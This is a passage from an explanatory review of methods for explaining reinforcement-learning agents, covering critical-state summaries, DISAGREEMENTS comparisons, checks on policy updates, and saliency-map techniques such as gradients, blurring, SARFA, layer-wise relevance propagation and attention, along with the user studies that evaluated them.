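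Sixty people took part, in three groups. One group saw the critical states, another saw a minute of continuous driving, and the third saw how the agents acted in randomly chosen states. Everyone saw both agents, rated each one, and said on a five-point scale how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

The trust ratings were inconclusive. People who had seen critical states tended to rate A above B, but the difference was not significant. People who had seen the minute of driving showed a similar but less consistent tendency, and those who had seen random states rated the two agents about the same.

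The decisions about taking control gave a clearer result. People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001), and neither of the other groups made this distinction. Seeing critical states therefore improved what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust follows differences in ability, even though the two agents were hard to distinguish by crash rate.

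However, Huang and colleagues combined the answers for all seven critical situations. B failed in at least two where A succeeded, and the combined result does not show whether people stepped in at those moments or were warier of B in general. People who had seen critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either agent, which may well be an improvement for A but may not be for B, the weaker driver. The study also compared only one pair of agents, with about twenty people in each group, and needs repeating with other agents.

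### Dangers the agent does not recognise

Critical states, like the other importance scores, depend on the agent's own estimates, so a summary may leave out dangers the agent has not learned about, such as hitting a pedestrian.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far an agent's estimates can be trusted for this purpose. They picked moments from an agent's play, replaced its next few actions with random ones, let it carry on as normal, and recorded how much reward it lost on average over many repetitions. They compared this real loss with the quick score that HIGHLIGHTS uses, the gap between the best and worst action. (For agents without Q-values, they used the gap between the logarithms of the action probabilities.)

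They describe the relationship as "noisy" and "weak". One of their agents averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21 at Pong, but its importance scores appeared to be too low for a whole band of situations. An agent can therefore act well even if its importance scores don't reliably show which of its actions matter.

Grushin and colleagues looked at the score just before each death of an agent in Beamrider, a shooting game. If the scores were unrelated to danger, about 5% of deaths would come right after a score in the top 5%. The actual figure was 47% for one agent and 22% for another trained with a different algorithm. The scores are therefore useful, but someone who reviewed only the top 5% of moments would have missed 53% of the first agent's deaths and 78% of the second's, and a summary of five or ten clips shows far fewer moments than that.

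Very strong agents have this problem too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A method that selected moments by these estimates would probably miss the moves that lost the game.

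Clips also can't show a situation that never arises in the recordings they are taken from, however good the agent's estimates are. People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before them, so recordings of its ordinary games would probably not have revealed it.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested how well viewers could predict an agent's behaviour in situations they had not watched. The agent moved through a small grid of four connected rooms. It had learned to reach its goal from one room and usually failed when it started in another. Each participant watched ten recordings. One group saw random recordings, and another saw recordings containing the agent's most critical states by the entropy definition. A third group saw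 "counterfactual" recordings, in which a separate program first steered the agent to a place it might not normally visit and then let it continue by itself.

Participants next saw the agent start in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The counterfactual group got 36.4% right, the critical-state group 14.6% and the random group 4%.

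Critical states predictably failed to help, since neither they nor the random recordings ever showed the agent in the room used for the test. More interestingly, people did much worse than chance. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeds, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Clips of competent behaviour seem to have encouraged that assumption.

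Each group had only ten people, and even those who saw the counterfactual recordings did only about as well as chance. When other participants predicted only whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given starting point, the three groups did about equally well (between 63% and 69% correct).

### Is a missing clip a warning?

By Huang and colleagues' argument, even if the agent doesn't recognise a danger, a user who knows the task can notice that the danger is missing from the agent's critical states and distrust the agent.

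Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a case in which this worked. They trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, then used a second network to generate images of situations in which the agent expected little future reward. The images contained other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. When they moved it to a simulator in which people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

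Generating images also partly fills the gaps in the recordings. In 73% of the generated images, more than a fifth of the pixels differed from those in the most similar training image. But the network that generates the images also learns from recordings, so it is unlikely to produce a kind of object or event that the recordings never included.

The people who noticed the missing pedestrians were researchers who had built both simulators and knew what might go wrong. The participants in the Pong study are a better guide to what ordinary users would notice, and their ratings count against the reply. The error-free set had only two critical states, and the faulty set lacked one of them, so the agent would probably miss balls coming from above. Even with so few states to track, people who saw the faulty set did not rate the agent significantly lower. They seem unlikely to do better with a car,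 where many more things can go wrong.

Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. That may be right, and people might be more suspicious of an agent that drives a car. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, this is the only one of these studies that tests the reply directly, and its result doesn't support the reply.

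Even a very attentive viewer cannot tell why a danger is missing from ten clips. The agent may not recognise the danger, the danger may never have come up in the recordings, or it may have ranked eleventh, in which case the agent may handle it perfectly well. Letting people request clips of particular situations, as ASQ-IT does, would help only if the situation came up in the recordings. Huang and colleagues propose working out how people generalise from the clips and then adding further states, critical or not, to correct their mistakes.

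### Why separate summaries can make two agents look alike

People choosing between two agents can compare a summary of each, as Amir and Amir's participants did with Pac-Man agents. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) points out two problems with this approach.

If both agents are good, the same states will probably be the most important for each, and the agents will act alike in them. For example, an emergency stop may rank first for two self-driving cars, and both may brake. Their summaries will then look alike even if one car tailgates and the other doesn't. If the summaries show different situations, such as one car at a junction and the other on a bridge, a viewer can't see how either car would have handled the other's situation.

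Amitai and Amir's method, DISAGREEMENTS, instead looks for states in which the two agents would act differently. It works as follows:

1. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. In every state, the algorithm also checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take.
2. When the two actions differ, the algorithm lets the Disagreer play on by itself from that state for a few steps (five in one of the test games, ten in the other) and records where it ends up.
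3. The algorithm then returns to the state where the agents parted, and the Leader continues from there until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles and the process starts again, because each Leader takes the game into different situations.

This produces too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm has to rank them. Many are trivial, such as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore compare the states the two agents have reached a few steps later.

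The two agents' Q-values may be on different scales, so the algorithm first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. The value V(s) of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. The importance of a disagreement is then

|V(last state of the Leader) − V(last state of the Disagreer)|

Suppose two driving agents disagree about whether to change lanes. Ten steps later, the Leader is on an open stretch of road that the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, a total of 1.7. The Disagreer is stuck behind a truck, in a state they value at 0.4 and 0.5, a total of 0.9. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between these totals, 0.8. It would have been zero if both agents had ended up in the same state.

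The measure works best when both agents would agree afterwards about which did better. If each agent values its own outcome at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both outcomes total 1.2 and the importance is zero, even though each agent strongly prefers its own outcome. This probably matters little when two agents pursue the same goal with different skill, but it could hide what a buyer wants to know when the agents have different goals, such as speed and safety. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a related method that counts disagreements due to preferences separately and identifies the features of a situation that one agent prefers more than the other.

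Comparing two agents can also reveal some dangers that a single agent would not recognise. If one car has learned to avoid pedestrians and the other hasn't, they will act differently when somebody steps into the road, and that moment will rank higher because the first car assigns a low value to a collision. If neither has learned to avoid pedestrians, there may be no disagreement to show.

### Whether people chose the better agent

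Amitai and Amir tested the method on three agents that played Frogger, the game that Sequeira and Gervasio had used. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points. An agent that was worse at seeing approaching cars averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. The 74 participants each saw videos for all three pairs and picked the better player in each pair. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary for each agent, with clips chosen by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. The other group saw DISAGREEMENTS videos showing both agents at once.

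People who saw the separate summaries often chose the wrong agent, even though the expert scored at least twice as much as either rival. Several wrote that the expert seemed indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip of its frog jumping back and forth between logs. People who saw the DISAGREEMENTS videos did significantly better on all three pairs, including the two weaker agents, whose scores were only 5,000 points apart (p = 0.018).

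The comparison was slightly uneven because the DISAGREEMENTS group saw each agent in ten clips instead of five. They watched two videos for each pair, one with each agent as Leader, and both agents appeared in each video. The extra footage may explain some of the advantage, but probably not most of it, since the problem with the separate summaries was that they showed an unrepresentative moment with nothing to compare it to.

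The results were weaker when people had to describe how agents differed. To test this, Amitai and Amir trained three highway-driving agents with different rewards. One was rewarded for speed and a clear lane ahead, one for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and one for speed and driving in the rightmost lane. Forty-five people used both kinds of summary and answered questions such as which of two agents gave more priority to a given trait.

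DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for only one of the two pairs, and largely by luck. The HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it driving only in the rightmost lane, so viewers took it for the agent that preferred that lane. On one question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse, though not significantly. In some of its clips the clear-lane agent had no cars ahead and could drive fast, which made it look less inclined to keep its distance. Contrasting two agents therefore does not protect viewers from unrepresentative clips. There is a good case for using DISAGREEMENTS to find the more skilful agent, at least in Frogger, but it is still unclear whether it helps people tell apart agents with different preferences.

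### Judging whether an update helped

The two agents being compared may also be an old and a new version of the same agent. Developers often update agents using feedback from people, and an update can make an agent worse, so a user who gives feedback has to decide whether to keep the updated agent.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every move. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and marked moves where they would have done something else. The agent then received a new policy.

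The researchers prepared six policies in advance, which differed, for instance, in how strongly they avoided lava. After a person corrected the agent, the system switched to a similar policy that agreed with as many of the corrections as possible, rather than retraining the agent on the spot. This kept the experiment manageable, but real retraining could produce subtler or stranger changes than a switch between six policies.

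The participants saw the change in one of four ways:

- Control: a message reported that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically.
- Same context: the old and new policies played side by side on the board where the person had given feedback.
- Random context: they played side by side on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- Salient contrast: they played side by side on a board where their scores differed most.

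Everyone outside the control group then chose which policy to keep. The instructions had warned all participants that updates could make the agent worse. Solomon and colleagues analysed 280 people's answers and counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over all 18 boards.

The salient-contrast group chose correctly significantly more often than each of the other groups. Nearly all of its advantage over the same-context group, which saw the same board again, came from updates that made the agent worse. For those updates, the salient-contrast group made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-context group, which therefore accepted most of them.

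Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a default belief that feedback helps. Earlier research also found evidence of such a bias, as people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it perform worse. The belief is also right more often than not. In the control group, where every update went through, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score.

But the 42.0% may have an explanation other than bias. Updates in the control group improved the agent's score on the feedback board 74% of the time, more often than they improved its average. Some updates therefore made the agent better on the corrected board but worse overall. Someone who saw only that board and accepted such an update was drawing a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. In fact, the same-context group did best at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. Bias and misleading evidence may both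 have played a part, but in either case, replaying the situation that the user has just corrected is a poor way to check an update.

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent should play another round, with a bonus that depended on the score. People in the salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, though the difference was significant only against the random-context group. It matters more for appropriate trust that, in the salient-contrast group, people who relied on the agent had ended up with better agents than people who chose to play themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference, which suggests their decisions had little to do with how good their agents were.

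Overall satisfaction was about the same in all three groups that saw a demonstration, even though some demonstrations were more useful than others. Participants who saw the same board again gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their feedback.

The method would be harder to use outside an experiment. To find the board with the largest difference, Solomon and colleagues calculated both policies' scores with the true point values, which the participants also knew. This avoids relying on the agent's own estimates, but developers usually ask for feedback because they have no formula for what the user wants. Those developers would have to look for large differences in behaviour instead, as DISAGREEMENTS does, or estimate the user's preferences from the same corrections that may have made the update worse.

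## How is a saliency map of an agent's decision made?

To make a saliency map, a program scores each part of the agent's input by how much it influences the output, then displays the scores as brightness or colour. Methods differ in how they measure influence and in which output they explain. That output can be the Q-value of the chosen action, the outputs for all the actions, or the agent's estimate of how good its situation is.

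*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which questioned whether saliency maps are faithful to the agent, divided the methods for making them into four families. Gradient methods calculate how much the agent's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Perturbation methods blur or cover part of the screen, object methods remove whole objects, and attention methods display the agent's own attention weights. A fifth family, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the pixels. Saulières found 32 papers on saliency maps for agents, of which 15 used attention, 10 perturbation (including object removal) and 7 gradients.

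### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, developed the gradient map for networks that classify images. They started from a simpler model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A neural network is more complex, but it behaves almost like this model for very small changes to a given image. Each pixel's weight is then the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel.

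For an agent that takes action a in state s, the score of pixel i is

M(i) = |∂Q(s, a) / ∂s(i)|

The method takes very little computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all 28,224 pixel values of an Atari state. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights.

In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wang, Schaul and colleagues used gradient maps on an agent whose network calculates each Q-value from two parts. One part, V(s), estimates how good the situation is. The other, the advantage A(s, a), estimates how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The researchers made a separate map for each part and laid it over the game in red.

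The two maps could look quite different. In the driving game Enduro, the map for V highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the score. The map for the advantage highlighted a car directly ahead, but showed very little when the road was clear, because steering hardly mattered then.

The main fault of gradient maps is that they show only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Suppose an agent's Q-value for going left drops by 50 as soon as a ghost is visible in the left corridor, however bright the ghost is. Dimming the ghost slightly would not change the Q-value, so the derivative is zero and the map leaves the ghost dark, even though removing the ghost would raise the Q-value by 50.

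*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* points out that the small change to the screen that would raise an output fastest may produce an image that could never occur in the game. The resulting maps are often hard to read, and making them requires access to the inside of the network.

A common variant, Grad-CAM, works with the patterns that a layer of filters detects instead of with raw pixels. It uses gradients to weight each pattern by its influence on the action, adds the patterns together and keeps only the positive part. Four of the seven gradient papers in Saulières's survey use it. Its drawback is that it ignores some of the network's layers.

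### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues, who made the maps of the Pong "kill shot", wanted to test changes that were large enough to matter but still looked realistic, so they blurred part of the image. A blur mostly removes information. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes the agent less certain of the ball's position. Earlier researchers had covered part of an image with a grey square, which adds edges and colour and might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant.

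The method works as follows:

1. Make a blurred copy, A, of the current frame, I.
2. Choose a pixel and create a mask, M, with a weight of 1 at that pixel that fades with distance, to about 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away.
3. Mix the two images, pixel by pixel, so that only the area around the chosen pixel is blurred: I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M.
4. Run the network on the altered frame and calculate the score of the chosen pixel, S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².

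Here π(I) is the list of the network's outputs, one per action, before the network converts them into probabilities. The score is half the sum of the squared changes in these outputs.

Suppose blurring one patch changes the outputs for three actions from (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.5, 0.6). The differences are −1.0, 0 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 1.25. The patch's score is half of that, 0.625.

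Doing this for every pixel of an 80-by-80 frame would take 6,400 runs of the network. Greydanus and colleagues used only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and enlarged the result. This still takes far more computation than a single backward pass, but it requires only the network's inputs and outputs.

Their agents also had an output, V, the value estimate, which estimated how good the situation was. A second map scores each patch by ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Greydanus and colleagues usually showed the action map in blue and the value map in red. In Space Invaders, an alien lit up in blue when the agent began to aim at it, and in red when the agent fired and a reward was close.

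The maps don't show how the agent's memory of earlier frames affects its decision, because the method blurs only the current frame. Greydanus and colleagues tested memory separately by shrinking the memory signal by 1%, and found that this affected the Pong and Breakout agents most just before the ball reached the paddle. They admit that any disturbance might have a large effect at that moment.

A more basic fault is that squaring the changes removes their sign. In the example above, blurring the patch made the first action less attractive. If it had made that action more attractive by the same amount, giving (3.0, 0.5, 0.6), the score would still have been 0.625. The map shows that a patch mattered, but not whether it counted for or against the action the agent took.

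### Removing whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), kept the sign and scored objects instead of pixels. Their program finds the objects by sliding a small picture of each kind, such as a ghost or a cherry, across the screen and looking for matches. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and calculates

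w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s₀ is the state without the object. Suppose Pac-Man moves right with a Q-value of 12. If removing a cherry lowers this to 7, the cherry scores +5 and is a "good" object. If removing a ghost raises it to 15, the ghost scores −3 and is a "bad" one.

Iyer and colleagues count two runs of the network per object, so a screen with ten objects takes twenty. Eleven would be enough, because the Q-value for the full screen does not change and so it needs computing only once. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent moved right, and the object map marked Pac-Man and the pellets along the path to the right. The gradient map of the same decision showed only a vague region.

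The method requires someone to supply a picture of every kind of object. Anything without a picture, such as the shape of a corridor, can't appear on the map. Supplying the pictures is manageable for an Atari game, where each object always looks much the same, but much harder for camera images. Iyer and colleagues also gave their agents the objects' locations as extra input during training, so the agents they explained were not quite standard.

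### SARFA: separating the action from the situation

An object may also raise or lower the Q-values of all the actions together, which does little to explain why the agent chose one of them. Every Q-value combines an estimate of how good the situation is with an estimate of how good the action is (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*), and the first estimate can easily dominate.

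For example, Wang, Schaul and colleagues measured the Q-values of an agent playing Seaquest, a game with 18 actions. The average state was worth about 15, but the best and second-best actions differed in value by only about 0.04. If blurring a patch lowered all 18 Q-values by 1, the patch would score 9 on a blur map, even though the agent would take the same action. If blurring a patch swapped the two best Q-values and so changed the action, the patch would score only 0.0016.

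*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to deal with this problem. Its example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it would make every white move worse, so both the blur score and the object score mark it as important.

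SARFA requires an effect to be specific to the chosen action, written â. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and then calculates how much of its share the chosen action loses when the state changes from s to s′:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 3, 2 and 1, which give them shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If removing a piece raises every Q-value by 2, to 5, 4 and 3, all the exponentials grow by the same factor and the shares don't change. Δp is therefore zero, as it should be, since the piece made no difference to which move was best.

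The effect should also be relevant, meaning that it should not mainly concern the other actions. In the same chess position, removing a certain black pawn would make a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the one Stockfish played. To discount such cases, SARFA calculates the shares of the other actions among themselves, before and after the change. It measures how far apart the two sets of shares are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if they are identical. The final score combines the two requirements:

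K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. The table shows all three scores for the example with Q-values of 3, 2 and 1, where the agent chooses the first action.

| Effect of the change | New Q-values | Blur score | Object score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action gains 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| The chosen action loses 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
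| One other action gains 3 | 3, 2, 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

SARFA ranks the three changes in the opposite order to the blur score. However, it only partly discounts the change in the last row, which resembles the removal of the pawn. The Q-value of the chosen action stayed the same in that row, and the simpler object score is zero. The discount is larger when the action that gains share started with very little, which is more likely in chess than in a game with three moves.

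Unlike the object score, SARFA also does not mark things that count against the chosen action, such as a ghost near Pac-Man's path, because its score is positive only if removing something makes that action less attractive. Like other perturbation methods, it needs one run for each thing removed or blurred.

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people solve chess puzzles. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 (roughly club level) each tried fifteen puzzles. They saw each puzzle either without a map or with one of the three methods' maps of the pieces that mattered to Stockfish's move.

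| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The SARFA maps helped players, while the blur maps seem to have hindered them. Puri and colleagues observed that the blur maps often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the solution. The result for the object method is harder to interpret because the paper's text describes the method's maps as marginally better than no map, but its figures show them to be far worse. Puri and colleagues had also written their own version of that method.

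Even the SARFA study measured something narrower than how well people understand an agent. The players had to find the best move, which Stockfish had already found, so a map of the pieces involved was a hint. The study did not test whether the players could predict Stockfish's move in another position or tell when it was wrong.

Puri and colleagues also asked three stronger players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles and compared their choices with the maps. SARFA agreed with the players more than the other two methods did, and it scored a randomly chosen important piece above a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time. But Huber, Limmer and André note that this measures agreement with human reasoning, and the program may have chosen its move differently.

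### What removing things cannot show

All methods that blur or remove parts of the input share some faults. They can't easily show that an absence mattered. If Pac-Man turns into a corridor because it is empty, blurring the black background leaves it black, so the corridor scores zero. Puri and colleagues suggest adding things too, such as an extra piece on an empty square. Removing things can also produce impossible situations, such as a game of Pong without a paddle, and the agent's response to these may mean little.

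Testing features one at a time can miss the importance of those that do the same job. Suppose two white pieces both protect a third. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still protects the third, so both score zero, even though removing both would lose the protected piece.

RISE and LIME, two older methods that were not designed for agents, hide several areas of the image at once. RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour, hides different combinations of them, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which patches are visible. Both methods need to run the network many times to cover enough combinations.

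### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the input pixels without changing the input (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*). For an agent, this output is the Q-value of the chosen action. The last layer passes this amount, called relevance, back to the layer before it, and each layer does the same until the relevance reaches the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' relevance scores add up to the Q-value.

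The usual way to divide a neuron's relevance is in proportion to what each input contributed. If input i has activation aᵢ and the connection to neuron k has weight wᵢₖ, its contribution is aᵢwᵢₖ, and it receives

Rᵢ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ aₕwₕₖ

where the sum is over all the inputs of neuron k. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from each.

Suppose a neuron receives a relevance of 8 and has three inputs, with activations 2, 1 and 2 and weights 1.5, 2 and −0.5. The table shows this rule alongside two others.

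| Input | Contribution | Proportional rule | Positive contributions only | Argmax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The proportional rule can become unstable. If the third contribution were −4.9 instead of −1, the contributions would add up to only 0.1, and the inputs would receive 240, 160 and −392. Counting only positive contributions avoids this, but the map then leaves out anything that counted against the action.

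The argmax rule, which Huber and colleagues used for their Pac-Man agents, assigns all the relevance to the input with the largest contribution. They wanted sparser maps because the positive-only rule highlighted nearly every object in the maze. With the argmax rule, the highlighting was concentrated around Pac-Man.

The difference comes from the structure of the network. A neuron in the third layer of filters depends on an area of 36 by 36 pixels, and the positive-only rule can spread its relevance over all of it. The argmax rule picks one neuron in the second layer and then one in the first, which depends on only 8 by 8 pixels. Huber and colleagues use the positive-only rule for the layers after the filters and for the last step, from the first layer to the pixels, where the argmax rule would leave only a few isolated dots.

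LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it requires access to the network's weights and a suitable rule for each type of layer. A larger problem is that very different ways of distributing relevance can all conserve the total, as the table shows. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation alone does not guarantee a meaningful explanation. A sparse map is easier to read, but it is sparse because of the rule, which is not evidence that the agent ignored everything else.

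LRP also divides up the whole Q-value, including the part that reflects how good the state is. In a state with a value of 15 where the best two actions differ by 0.04, nearly all of the relevance is unrelated to why the agent preferred one action to the other. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that their maps do not distinguish between actions.

### Attention layers inside the agent

All of these methods explain an agent after training. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues instead built an agent that has to select which parts of each frame to use, and displayed its selection.

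The first part of their network turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key, which is a list of numbers describing what is there and where it is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The part of the network that chooses actions sends out four queries, based on what it remembers from the previous step. For each query q, the network compares q with the key K of every cell and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

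A(i, j) = exp(q · K(i, j)) / Σ exp(q · K)

The answer to the query is the sum of all the cells' values, each multiplied by its weight. For example, if there were only three cells and the comparisons gave 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the answer would come mostly from the first cell. The part of the agent that chooses actions gets information about the current frame only from these four answers.

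The attention weights form the map, and displaying them takes almost no computation. But the agent must have attention built in before training, so the method can't explain an existing agent built without it. Across 57 Atari games, the median score with attention was 407% of a human's, compared with 285% for a similar network without it. On a few games, though, the agent with attention hardly learned anything. It reached 0.6% of the human score on Kangaroo, where the network without attention reached 179%.

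Attention maps can show that an agent is monitoring an empty part of the screen, which blurring misses. In Space Invaders, the agent kept its attention on spots on either side of its ship and dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Blurring such a spot while it was empty would have had no effect. When Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, the agents did about as well as before on the four games tested, so they were mostly using the cells with high weights.

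Each highlighted cell, however, combines information from an area of the frame and from earlier frames, so it doesn't correspond exactly to a patch of the current screen, and the agent may be using something that is no longer there. The weights also show where the agent gets its information but not what effect the information has, so Mott and colleagues had to use the blur method as well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they found that one of the four queries mostly affected the choice of action, while another, which scanned the paths ahead, mostly affected the value estimate.

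"Attention map" therefore has two meanings. It can refer to weights that an agent uses to select information, as in Mott and colleagues' work. Saulières notes that people also use it for saliency maps in general, including maps of agents that have no attention layer. The 15 attention papers counted in Saulières's survey even include the 2019 paper in which Huber and two colleagues introduced the argmax rule, which they applied to ordinary networks. When a study reports what an agent "attends to", readers have to check which kind of map it used.

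### Laying the maps over video

A saliency map explains only one of the many decisions in a clip. Huber and colleagues' agents made one decision every four frames, so viewers of their videos had about 0.13 seconds to look at each map.

A video of the agent also has to display something with the frames between decisions. LRP produces a map for each of the four frames in a state, and all four maps explain the action the agent takes after the fourth frame. During the first three frames, the agent is still repeating its previous action, so showing these frames with their own maps would pair the movement on screen with the explanation of a different decision.

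Huber and colleagues therefore showed an unblended map only for the fourth frame. For the three frames before it, they blended gradually from the previous map to the new one. For example, a pixel that scored 0.2 in the old map and 1.0 in the new one might appear as 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and then 1.0. This reduces flicker, which people had complained about in pilot studies. But three frames out of four then show a map that doesn't explain any actual decision and partly reflects one the agent has yet to make.

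The game also flickers, because the Atari version of Pac-Man does not draw every object in every frame. To fix this, Huber and colleagues set each pixel to the brighter of its values in the current and previous frames. Some oddities remained, such as red pellets showing through blue ghosts.

They also rescaled the four maps for each decision together, so that the highest score was always 1 and the lowest 0. This preserves differences between the four frames but not between decisions, so equally bright spots at two moments in a clip may represent very different amounts of relevance. They then added the maps to the green channel of the picture. Because viewers have to tell this green from the game's own colours, they excluded colour-blind people from the study.

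## Do saliency maps show what the agent really relies on?

Two saliency methods can mark different parts of the same screen, and a viewer cannot tell from the maps alone which one is right. The maps should be judged on fidelity, which is how accurately they reflect what the agent's network computes. Fidelity is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance what a trained network relies on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a cue to the game, and their result is the best evidence in favour of saliency maps.

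### A cue that the researchers planted

The researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightness of these pixels encoded the move that an expert agent was most likely to make. They then trained agents to copy the expert, which an agent could do by using the hints and ignoring the game. A control group was trained in the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game.

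After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell by watching them play which ones had learned to use the hint pixels. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because they marked the hint pixels for those agents.

Greydanus and colleagues then tested whether non-experts could see the difference. They showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

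| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that read the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing might have helped a little even without maps. But the students generally said they changed their minds after seeing that one agent attended to "the green dots". When asked what that agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards. Still, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent, although the cue was about as obvious as possible.

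*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues checked their maps against a known answer. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console as a program in which every step is known and gradients can flow from the screen back to the memory. Researchers could use it to test whether an explanation method recovers a mechanism they already understand. But the known mechanism is the console's, and an agent playing on it would be as opaque as before.

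### Claims that nobody tested

Most claims based on saliency maps have not been checked by experiment. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

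Those three claims held up. Researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its submarine ran low on oxygen, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. A Space Invaders agent that tended to shoot from the left kept doing so when researchers inverted the aliens' formation, and failed to clear them. These three results are weak evidence for the other 43 claims, since researchers may be more likely to test and report the claims they are surest of.

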